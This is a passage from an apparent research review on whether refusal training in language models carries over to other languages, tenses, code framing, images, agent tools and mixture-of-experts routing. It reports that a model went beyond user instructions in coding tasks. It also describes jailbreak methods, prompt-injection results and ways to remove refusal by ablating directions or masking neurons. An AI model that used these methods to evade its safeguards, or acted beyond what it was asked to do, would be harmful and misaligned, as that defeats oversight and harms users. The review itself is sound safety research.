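| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the share of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages and by about half as much in low-resource ones. The training data included examples in the low-resource languages too, so the gap is not a failure of transfer. Even training in Hausa or Igbo helped little. Shen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is pretraining, which included too little text in these languages.

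Other causes are possible. A translation model with 1.3 billion parameters produced the training data, the test requests and the English versions of the answers, and it probably made more mistakes in Igbo than in Spanish. Fewer than three in ten answers in the languages with little text were relevant, so the harmful rates describe a minority of answers. Reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned model more harmful in both groups, which suggests that this stage went badly for reasons unrelated to language.

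Meta's chat version is better evidence for the pretraining explanation. Its training taught the model to follow instructions in languages with a lot of text, where the share of relevant answers rose from 33.0% to 90.8%. In the other languages, the share rose only to 36.8%. Instruction-following therefore carried over as poorly as refusal did, and the main problem was the model's weakness in those languages.

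Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one language at a time. Training in a language with a lot of text reduced harmful answers only in languages with a lot of text, and training in a language with little text did not reduce them in either group. This test addresses transfer most directly, and it shows that transfer depends on the languages involved.

### Why the two studies disagree

In one study, English training cut Llama-2-7B's toxicity across 17 languages from 55.5% to 21.4%. In another, refusal training on the same model barely worked in Hausa or Igbo, so the choice of model can't fully explain the difference.

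Part of the difference comes from which languages were tested. Li and colleagues could test only languages that Google's toxicity classifier supports, which have plenty of text online. They didn't test Hausa, Igbo or Kamba. The two studies' results for better-resourced languages are closer than they first appear, though Li and colleagues read Shen's results as showing only limited transfer of refusal even to Chinese.

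Refusing harmful requests also requires more of a model than writing less toxic text. To write less toxic text, a model only has to make certain continuations less likely. Li and colleagues found that toxic words in several languages already depended on the same neurons, so suppressing them in English also suppressed them in the other languages. To refuse, a model has to recognise from the request that an answer would be harmful and then write a different kind of response. A model can therefore use the same neurons for toxic words in English and another language, yet lack the mechanism for refusing in that other language.

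The training methods also differed. Li's team trained on pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, which isolates the one feature they wanted to change, while Shen's team used complete conversations that vary in many ways. Nobody has trained one model on toxicity and refusal with the same method and tested both in the same languages, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

### Newer multilingual tests

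By 2023 there was evidence that a model's refusals in English are a poor guide to its refusals in other languages. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four widely used models and found that all four were less safe in every other language tested than in English. Llama-2-Chat was less safe than Vicuna, another open model, in English but safer in the other languages. The researchers attribute this to Llama-2-Chat's base model, which is stronger than the original Llama that Vicuna was built on.

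Large gaps remain in more recent open models. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, report harmful-response rates on translated versions of two sets of requests, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Model and test | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 1.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
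| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 2.5% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

On AdvBench-x, the two models are almost equally safe in English, but Llama gives harmful answers to nearly half the Swahili requests and Gemma to about one in twenty. Aziz and colleagues found the same contrast with different requests, so the difference is unlikely to be an artifact of one test. Both models are dense and of similar size, so a larger share of common parameters does not explain why Gemma refuses more reliably in Swahili.

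The ranking of the languages also depends on the requests. Llama did much worse in Swahili than in Korean on AdvBench-x, but much better on MultiJail. The amount of text available in a language therefore can't fully predict where refusal fails.

Safety training may work in a language on one test but not on another. Miao and colleagues applied several standard training methods to Llama-3.1-8B for comparison with their own. DPO lowered the model's harmful-response rate in Swahili from 48.6% to 18.2% on AdvBench-x, but only from 37.8% to 37.1% on MultiJail. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the AdvBench-x rate by about as much and slightly raised the MultiJail rate. For each method, the language, model and training were the same on both tests and only the requests differed, so a safety gap measured in Swahili can depend on the kind of request tested.

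Governments have also tested safeguards in different languages. In 2025, Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with bodies from countries including Japan, Kenya and the UK. They ran more than 6,000 newly translated prompts through two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The reliability of the automated judges, compared with human reviewers, also varied. Studies that rely on an automated judge may therefore overstate or understate a gap between languages, because the judge itself can be less reliable in some languages, such as Swahili.

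For the newest commercial models, the published evidence is better on formats than on languages. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the chapters on model safety and robustness have sections on images, agents and jailbreaks, but none on languages. Strong overall results on those tests can't rule out a weakness in Bengali or Swahili.

### Another tense, or a programming task

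Rewording requests within English removes most of the doubt about whether the model understands them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the original requests. With 20 attempts at rewording each request, it gave at least one harmful answer for 88% of them. Comparing 20 attempts with a single one exaggerates the effect, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Rewording in the future tense had less effect.

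A question about the past isn't quite the same request as one about the present. People have good reasons to ask about history, and much of the training text about past crimes is harmless. The models may have reasonably learned from refusal training that such questions are usually innocent, but they still failed by giving instructions somebody could use today.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of past-tense requests, and it learned to refuse them. The architecture stayed the same, so the network was able to connect these requests to refusal but had lacked suitable examples.

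*CodeAttack* (2024) found a similar weakness with harmful requests presented as programming tasks. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 models gave harmful answers more than 80% of the time, and they refused less often as the tasks looked less like ordinary language. The models understood the tasks well enough to complete them, so poor understanding is an unlikely explanation for their failure to refuse. These models are now old, and developers have had more than two years to add such examples to training, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

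### Pictures

Switching from text to images changes the input more than switching tense does. A typical open vision-language model has a separate component that turns a picture into activations. The same language model layers then process these alongside the activations for text. In principle, refusal learned from text could work on pictures if the image component produces activations in a form that the later layers can use. Wu and colleagues' results with separate language layers depended on the same condition.

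In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024), Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues used text alone to train vision-language models to stop giving harmful answers. Afterwards, the harmful-response rate was below 8% on six datasets, for both text attacks and attacks that combined text with images. Training on images and text together gave no further benefit and took up to six times as much computation.

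This is some of the best evidence for transfer between formats, because the researchers controlled what the safety training contained. But when a test combines a picture with text, the model can sometimes detect the harm from the text alone. A stricter test would put the harmful part of the request only in the picture and check separately that the model can describe it.

OpenAI tests its own models on disallowed requests that combine text and images. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results about level with those of earlier models, with small declines that are not statistically significant. GPT-6 Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, apart from a decline on hateful content that could be due to chance. OpenAI ran these tests without the product's classifiers and other safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

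The scores can't show that refusal transferred from text, because OpenAI may have trained the models on refusals of image requests.

### Agents and tools

Requests to agents test whether a model will decline to act, as well as whether it recognises a harmful request. The model may have to decline several steps into a task, after each earlier step looked harmless. The models that Gupta and colleagues tested had already refused matching requests in chat, so they probably understood the words when they carried out the versions with tools.

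OpenAI scores the model's actions in these tests as well as its final answer. It found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at recognising harm in requests to agents and at avoiding harmful actions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

GPT-5.6 shows that a model's behaviour in chat and its behaviour as an agent can change separately. Simulations based on real conversations predicted about as much disallowed content from GPT-5.6 Sol as from its predecessor, GPT-5.5. But in coding tasks with tools, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely to go beyond what the user wanted, including by taking actions that nobody had asked for. The rates were low, and overreach is a different failure from helping with a harmful request, but the stable chat results did not predict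 the increase.

OpenAI's tests of *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads text containing hostile instructions, show that robustness can vary considerably even among tools. One test hid the instructions in data from connected services, and another hid them in the results of searches and function calls. The scores are the share of attacks that the model resisted.

| Model | Connected services | Search and function calls |
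|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.4 resisted almost every attack in one setting but fell to about three in ten in the other. The attacks on search and function calls were stronger, so the setting isn't the only difference. OpenAI dropped both tests for GPT-6 Astra because recent models do so well on them.

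OpenAI replaced them with attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red. For attacks that plant instructions in third-party content, the share resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer. But OpenAI also uses GPT-Red in training, so this result mostly measures how well the model learned what it was taught.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra are more useful for judging generalization. Half the prompts in each fixed set were written by an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training. A second test used attackers that adapt over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. GPT-6 Astra resisted these adaptive attackers better than earlier models did, which OpenAI calls promising evidence that robustness generalizes. Using a new attacker does test generalization, but more narrowly than using a new language or a new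 kind of tool would.

### Telling the explanations apart

The simplest way to check whether a model understands a new language or format is to ask harmless questions in it. Miao and colleagues give an example in which a model answers a general-knowledge question correctly in a language and then gives an unsafe answer to a harmful request in the same language. They take this as a sign that poor understanding isn't the main cause. One easy question is weak evidence, because a harmful request may use rarer words. The harmless questions should match the harmful requests in topic, length and difficulty.

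A second check is to ask the model whether each request is harmful and compare its answers with its refusals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Swahili, and correctly labels 85% of the Swahili requests as harmful. If it refused every request it recognised as harmful, it would refuse about 85% of the Swahili ones. Poor recognition would then account for about 10 points of the 55-point gap, and a missing connection between recognition and refusal for the other 45. Poor recognition probably accounts for more than this, because the question prompts the model to look for harm.

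Researchers can also have the model translate a Swahili request into English, then submit that translation in a new chat. If the model refuses its own translation, it understood the Swahili well enough to preserve what made the request harmful. For images, researchers can have the model write a description and submit that instead.

Further training can show whether a model doesn't understand requests in a new form or understands them but hasn't connected them to refusal. If a few examples in the new form are enough to restore refusal, the model probably already had the ability. Past-tense requests fit this pattern, but Llama-2-7B's results in Hausa and Igbo don't, since even direct training in those languages helped little. A model that lacks understanding needs a different remedy, because more refusal data would mostly be wasted on it.

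None of these checks shows whether variety in the training data matters, because examples of the tested form will help under several explanations. To test variety, researchers have to add other languages or formats while still leaving out the one they test, for instance by training on every language but one and testing on that one. They should keep the total number of examples the same, or the effect of more data could be mistaken for the effect of more varied data. Kutasov and colleagues' chats with unused tool descriptions came close to such a test for formats.

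These comparisons suggest that the gaps have different causes. In older models, poor comprehension explains much of the failure in languages with very little text. It explains much less of the failure with tense, code and tools, where the models' comprehension was plainly adequate. Newer models seem to fall in between in languages such as Swahili, where the activations that Aziz and colleagues measured suggest a missing connection. Miao and colleagues reach a similar view from sparse pathways that languages share inside the model.

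The best evidence about the role of shared parameters comes from cases where the gap closed without a change in architecture. Models got better at refusing harmful requests phrased in the past tense after training on new examples, and text-only training was enough to make some vision-language models safer with images. As with the held-out tasks, the amount of parameter sharing can't explain the improvement.

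### What finished models can hide

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a model generalized a behaviour or was trained on it directly. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Shen and colleagues point out that Meta did not reveal which languages were in the safety data for Llama-2-Chat, an earlier model.

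The architecture matters as much as the data. People outside the company that built a model can't relate its results to parameter sharing unless they know whether it is dense and, if it isn't, which experts its Swahili tokens use.

Safeguards outside the model can also be mistaken for generalization. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. If Fable blocked a dangerous biology request in Swahili and Mythos answered it, the difference would come from those safeguards, because the alignment training would have generalized equally in both.

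A test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that such safeguards can conceal large differences in how models behave without them. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks, received early access to the model in October 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes results on requests for help with evading biological screening. With the external biology classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, unlike earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra. Every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a user of the finished product would not have seen this difference.

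SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set. The assessment took less than three weeks from first access to final report. The update improved the model, but once a developer has corrected a model in response to a test, a perfect score on that test no longer shows how far the original training generalized. The same applies to languages and formats that developers test routinely.

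The choice of test cases can also make new models look safer than they are. OpenAI builds some of its hardest sets from conversations in which its existing models did poorly, and attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat past GPT models. The older models do badly on these sets partly because the prompts were chosen or written to target their weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would score better even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI warns that the older models' scores on the jailbreak sets don't represent their behaviour in ordinary use.

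Forecasts from real conversations avoid that bias but leave out some formats. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. The sample excluded conversations with images or other media, so we can't tell from the estimate whether refusal is weaker in those formats. The estimate also averages over all languages. If 1% of turns were in Swahili and the model broke the policy ten times as often in those turns as in the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 9%, which could be mistaken for noise.

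## Measurements of where safety behaviour sits inside a model

Tests in other languages and formats suggest that models often recognise a harmful request and answer it anyway. Researchers can examine this more directly by finding the components that produce a refusal and checking whether they are the same for Swahili and English requests. In a dense model, this is more informative than counting shared weights, because every input uses all the main weights.

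### Observing a component and changing it

Activity is the easiest thing to measure. Researchers run harmful and harmless requests through a model and look for neurons, or directions in the activations, that respond differently to the two. (A neuron is one number in a layer's intermediate list, and a direction is a fixed weighted combination of many such numbers.) But this activity can be a by-product of the safety behaviour rather than its cause, in which case changing the activity may not change the behaviour.

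To test whether a component contributes to a behaviour, researchers change the component and see whether the behaviour changes. They can mask a neuron, for example by fixing it at its average value on ordinary requests, or strengthen a signal. Either way, they also need to change the same number of random components as a control, because any damage to a network might disrupt refusal.

The harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues found still picked out harmful requests in languages where the models often answered them. In most of the 23 languages tested, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher on this direction than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Someone who looked only at activity would wrongly conclude that the models handled these languages safely.

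Harmful requests scored lower on the signal in languages with little text. When the team strengthened the signal, the models refused more of these requests, though these languages needed a bigger boost. Part of the gap therefore seems to come from a signal that is present but too weak to trigger a refusal. The models still answered some harmful requests after the boost, so this isn't the whole explanation. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) reports a related split in a mixture-of-experts model, which represents harm almost identically across languages but produces the refusal later, along a different direction.

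### Pathways that languages share

Miao and colleagues looked for routes through the network because they thought a refusal depends on neurons in successive layers working together. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages, including Chinese, Swahili and Nepali.

For each language, they collected 802 harmful requests with refusals and 1,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. They scored every neuron in the feed-forward networks by how much it contributed to the response. In each layer, they kept the top 3% for refusals, then discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary answers. This left neurons that matter much more for refusing than for answering in general.

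They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair passed either of two tests. The first is that the two neurons tend to be active together on harmful requests, and more so than on ordinary ones. The second is that setting the earlier neuron to its average value on ordinary requests changes the later one much more than doing the same to a random neuron. A language's safety pathways are all of these links, and its shared pathways are the ones that English also has.

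The table shows harmful-response rates, averaged over languages other than English, when the team masked these pathways. The team masked the same number of random pathways as shared ones.

| Model and test | Nothing masked | Random pathways | Shared pathways | All the language's pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4% | 31.2% | 52.7% | 60.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5% | 32.3% | 91.7% | 82.7% |
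| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% | 77.4% |

Refusal in other languages depends on neurons that refusal in English also uses. Masking random neurons is a weak control, because most neurons matter little for anything. Miao and colleagues therefore ran a stricter control on Qwen3-8B, masking neurons outside the pathways that were about as important for refusal, and about as active on harmful requests, as the pathway neurons. This raised the harmful-response rate by 9.3 points on AdvBench-x and hardly at all on MultiJail, whereas masking the pathway neurons raised it by 61.1 and 36.4 points. The links between layers seem to carry information that the importance of individual neurons does not capture.

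In Qwen3-8B, masking only the shared pathways surprisingly did more damage than masking all the pathways, including the shared ones. Some of the other neurons may promote answering, or masking more of the network may have produced more useless answers, which a judge would count as harmless. Miao and colleagues don't report testing the masked models' general ability, so we can't tell.

Languages that shared more pathways with English were also safer to begin with. This is a correlation, and the amount of pretraining text in each language could explain both the shared pathways and the safety.

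*Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by an overlapping group, found weaker effects from masking neurons in the attention layers. Masking the safety neurons shared with English raised the average harmful-response rate on AdvBench-x by 9.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.4 for Llama-3.1-8B, while random masking had almost no effect. Masking all of each language's safety neurons raised the rates by 25.9 and 36.8 points. These increases are much larger, even allowing for the inclusion of English only in the second average, although the paper calls the two effects comparable. Much of what supports refusal in a language may therefore be specific to that language, at least in the attention layers.

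### Training only the pathways

Masking tests which components a model's refusals currently depend on. To see whether changing those components affects responses to new inputs, Miao and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in English and in translation, updating only the parameters of the English safety pathways. For comparison, they trained other copies by updating only random pathways, only LoRA adapters, or all the weights. The table gives harmful-response rates on MultiJail, averaged over languages.

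| Weights trained | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 28.1% | 31.9% |
| Random pathways | 9.6% | 26.9% | 9.0% |
| All | 8.7% | 24.5% | 8.9% |
| LoRA adapters | 2.5% | 24.9% | 5.9% |
| English safety pathways | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

The English pathways contain 0.46% to 0.71% of each model's parameters, yet training them alone gave safer results than training all the weights. The difference was largest for Qwen3-8B. The choice of weights mattered much less in Llama, where training random pathways worked about as well as training all the weights. On AdvBench-x, however, fully training Llama did slightly better than training its English pathways (0.7% against 0.9%).

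The comparison with full training is also not quite fair. Full training used a learning rate 2.5 times as high and made five passes through the data instead of three, so it may have damaged the models in ways that gentler settings would not. The random pathways are a better comparison because they match the safety pathways in size.

Pathway training had few side effects. Llama's score went from 40.7% to 40.9% on multilingual mathematics and from 51.9% to 51.4% on general knowledge. Qwen3-8B refused more harmless requests that look harmful, 5.6% compared with 1.6%.

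Because the models in the table were trained on refusals in several languages, the results are stronger evidence of efficient learning than of transfer. To test transfer, Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data and then tested the model in that language. Over five languages, the average harmful-response rate on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The rate fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B by training attention neurons, and the average over five held-out languages fell from about 41% to 10%.

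An appendix to the pathway study covers training on English refusals alone. Gemma's average on MultiJail fell from 12.3% to 3.9%, so English examples may have been nearly enough for this model. Qwen3-8B improved on AdvBench-x, from 22.8% to 5.9%, but worsened on MultiJail, from 15.2% to 23.4%.

That apparent rise is uncertain because the starting figures differ between tables. Before any training, Qwen3-8B's rate on MultiJail is 43.9% in the masking results, 28.1% in the comparison of training methods and 15.2% in this table. The tables cover different languages, which explains part of the difference, but not why Gemma's rate in Bengali on MultiJail is 20.3% in one table and 13.0% in another. Comparisons within a table are safer than comparisons between tables, but the 15.2% is so far below the other two figures that English training may not have made Qwen3-8B worse.

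Zhang and colleagues also trained models on English alone, and the results were more erratic. On AdvBench-x, Llama-3.1-8B's average rate fell from 30.2% to 7.2%, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 7.8% to 42.9%. Gemma had improved in the pathway study, where the training changed feed-forward neurons instead of attention neurons. In all these runs, English and the other languages shared the whole network. Training a dense model on English refusals can therefore make it much safer or much more dangerous in other languages, depending on the model and on which weights the training changes.

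Miao and colleagues explain transfer by applying the formula for a single training step to the shared pathways. Under this formula, English training should help in Swahili if the gradients for the two languages agree. To check this, they measured how each neuron's activity differs between harmful and ordinary requests. The pattern of differences was similar in English and the other languages on the shared pathways, and much less similar on random pathways. But this test compares activations, so it supports the claim about gradients only indirectly.

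### One refusal direction for many languages

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses in English. Later work found that several directions can control refusal and that models have a separate signal for harmfulness, according to the review of the field in *Minionese* (2026).

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether removing a refusal direction found in one language also weakens refusal in others, using 14 languages and models from four families. Removing the direction found in English made the models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found in German, Chinese and Thai also worked. In the three models they tested most closely, removing any one of these four directions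 made the models answer roughly 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly all the languages.

The models seem to refuse through a common signal, even in languages with different scripts and little shared vocabulary. If each language had its own mechanism for refusal, a change based on German would have had little effect on refusal in Thai.

Safety behaviour was weak in Yoruba, where Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.9% of harmful requests before any intervention, compared with 1.9% in English. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in such languages. Aziz and colleagues dispute this, since they found that the two were still fairly easy to tell apart but the harmful ones scored too low. The disagreement is partly about degree, because a weaker signal can bring the two groups closer together while leaving them distinguishable.

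*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English. The refusal direction found in Belarusian affected refusal in all four languages, though least in Bashkir.

Removing the directions found in Bashkir and Tajik did not make the model refuse less in those languages. Removing the Bashkir direction also left English almost unchanged, at 5.9%. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language. This seems slightly too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%.

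The failure is probably due as much to the measurement as to the model. The signal behind refusal is hard to find in a language where the model hardly ever refuses. Ivanova also extracted every direction at the layer that worked best for English, while the Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers later. Strengthening the English direction still cut the share of harmful requests answered from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

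A signal learned in a language where refusal works well can therefore influence refusal in a language where it works badly, but the reverse is much less reliable. The study covered only one model and three added languages. Ivanova used Russian, Turkish and Farsi to check the machine translations, but had no native knowledge of the three added languages.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

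Emergent misalignment raises the same question about bad behaviour. Training on insecure code or bad medical advice might create a new tendency that happens to affect everything, or it might strengthen one that the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same text through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations therefore reflected how the speaker was described. Nadaf did this for medicine, finance, extreme sports and code, and for each found a *subspace*, here spanned by four directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.0008 for random subspaces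 of that size.

An instruction about character might also change the writing style, so Nadaf found subspaces for style and topic in the same way. About 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, and about 90% lay outside the topic subspace.

Nadaf then changed the subspace and measured how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to its training:

| Change | Persona subspace | Random control |
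|---|---|---|
| Blocked in the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning | 0.0% (27.7% without blocking) | 27.5% |
| Added to the original model, with no fine-tuning | up to 45.4% | 0% |

The subspace partly overlaps a direction associated with the model's normal assistant character, so blocking it might have worked by disrupting that character in general. Nadaf repeated the test with the overlap removed, and the rate was again 0.0%.

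These are strong controls, but the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained to give. Its score on the narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero. Blocking the subspace may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, leaving no bad behaviour to generalize. The result would be more convincing if the model had learned the bad advice and kept it within one subject. Blocking the subspace after fine-tuning removed only 36% of the misalignment, so the trained behaviour may also depend on parts of the model outside that subspace.

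Nadaf worked with an instruction-tuned model, so the subspace could come from pretraining or from later alignment training. All the measurements come from this one model, but Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt blocked a similar direction in models of two other sizes and that misalignment fell in both.

A different kind of evidence supports the same conclusion. In a study of what shapes emergent misalignment, Zhang and colleagues compared activations before and after narrow fine-tuning in models with 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning shifted the activations on unrelated test questions in much the same directions as those on the training prompts. The shifts were more alike where the questions and prompts had more similar activations before fine-tuning, at least at the last token. The team did not manipulate the activations directly, so this is a correlation.

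### Shared weights and shared activations

Nadaf's most informative result about parameters came from preventing training from changing the weights along the persona subspace, rather than blocking that subspace in the activations. This had almost no effect. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let W be a matrix whose output goes into the activations, x its input and v a persona direction. The amount that W writes along v is

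v·(Wx)

The restriction keeps training from changing v·W. But changes earlier in the network can turn the input x into x + d, which changes the amount written along v by v·(Wd). The persona signal can therefore grow even though no weight has moved in its direction. The two experiments also trained different sets of matrices, so Nadaf compares each with its own control and not directly with the other.

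Finding the activations that carry a behaviour does not show which weights training changed to produce it. Separate networks can also have similar activations, as Wu and colleagues found when a rotation was enough to connect models trained on different languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) split a single model's activations into thousands of *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept, and found that different features can write in similar directions. Two languages can therefore produce similar signals without using the same features.

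Transfer seems to depend on whether a new input engages the components that training changed, and on whether the change affects it in the same way as the training inputs. It seems to depend much less on how many weights changed. Training only the safety pathways, about 0.6% of Qwen3-8B's weights, made the model far safer than training all of it, while training the same number of weights in random pathways barely helped. The refusal direction also fits this account, since it has an effect in languages with little else in common. Llama is the exception, because training random pathways worked nearly as well as training the safety pathways.

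The evidence for this account is still indirect. A better test would be to train the English pathways on English refusals, once updating only the part they share with Swahili and once updating only the rest. If refusal in Swahili improved only when the shared part was trained, the shared components would be responsible for the transfer. Miao and colleagues' method could be used for this, but they always trained the English pathways as a whole.

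### Side effects and overlap with other abilities

Changing a component to test its role in safety can damage the model's other abilities. Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced features linked to harmful answers in Vietnamese with the corresponding Chinese ones, and suppressed some features linked to safe answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers fell by only 4 points, and the share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 points. The model had mostly switched language, and judges rated only 64% of its answers as fully fluent. The same change left Llama-3.1-8B writing almost entirely in Vietnamese.

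Side effects like these could distort masking results. A masked model might stop refusing because masking damaged something more general, such as its trained behaviour as an assistant. Miao and colleagues report high rates of harmful answers, which makes total breakdown unlikely, because a model that can't write sensible text couldn't give so many. The judging is also less reliable outside English. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of a second automated judge in 97% of cases in English and 65% in Swahili.

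Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether safety has a separate place in the network. In five models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, they found the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. Then they fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the effect than keeping an equal part along random directions, for both mathematics and harmful answers. When they trained on a mixture of the two and removed the part of the update along those directions, mathematical ability and harmfulness fell together.

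Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning. This is compatible with Miao and colleagues' results, because a component can be necessary for refusal and also serve other functions. The teams also used different selection criteria. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions that alignment training changed most, while Miao and colleagues excluded neurons that matter for ordinary answers. Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations, but a direction could still separate them, since two groups can overlap in most dimensions and differ in one.

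If safety is partly entangled with general ability, the idea that a small shared module carries refusal between languages is too simple. Upadhyaya and Sikdar complicate it further by finding that, in Llama and Gemma, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers, while the features that best predicted safe or harmful answers came later. English also shared fewer of these later features than the other languages did, which is surprising given how well the English refusal direction works in other languages. They looked at only the five strongest features of each kind per layer, so they may have missed much of what languages share.

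Most of the models in these studies have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, and nearly all are dense. Larger models may organise refusal differently, and outside researchers can't make these measurements on commercial models with private weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers would also have to identify which experts process each request.

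## Safety training in mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest open-weight models are mixtures of experts, so their developers already teach refusal to networks that may use partly different sets of weights to process two harmful requests. The models' published specifications are enough to estimate how much those sets can differ.

### How much every token shares

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active on each token. In 92 of its 93 layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts. If each expert has three weight matrices, as is usual, it contains 3 × 3,584 × 3,072 weights, or about 33 million. The experts picked for one token then hold 33 million × 16 × 92 weights, or about 48.6 billion. The other 55 billion or so are the same for every token. (By the same calculation, all the routed experts together hold about 2.7 trillion weights,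 which fits the published total.)

For some models, the specifications give only an upper limit on how many routed-expert parameters each token uses. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports that the model stores 284 billion parameters and activates 13 billion per token, using 6 of 256 routed experts. Even if routed experts held all 284 billion, one token would use only 6/256 of them, or 6.7 billion. Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 8 of 128 experts per token and has no shared expert, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026).

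| Model | Active per token | Depends on routing | Used on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | about 47% | about 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | at most 51% | at least 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 22 billion | at most 67% | at least 33% |

Many of the weights active on a token are common to all tokens, even without a shared expert. In the 31.7-billion-parameter model described earlier, shared experts make up only about 14% of the weights active on a token, while attention and other common layers make up about another 45%, based on the exact counts in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. None of these models comes close to giving each input its own network, and safety training that updates all the weights always changes some that a new input will use.

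Routing isn't always trainable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that in the first few layers of DeepSeek's newest models, a fixed rule picks the experts based only on the token's identity. In those layers, a given token goes to the same experts in every context, and safety training can't change that.

### Becoming safer by rerouting

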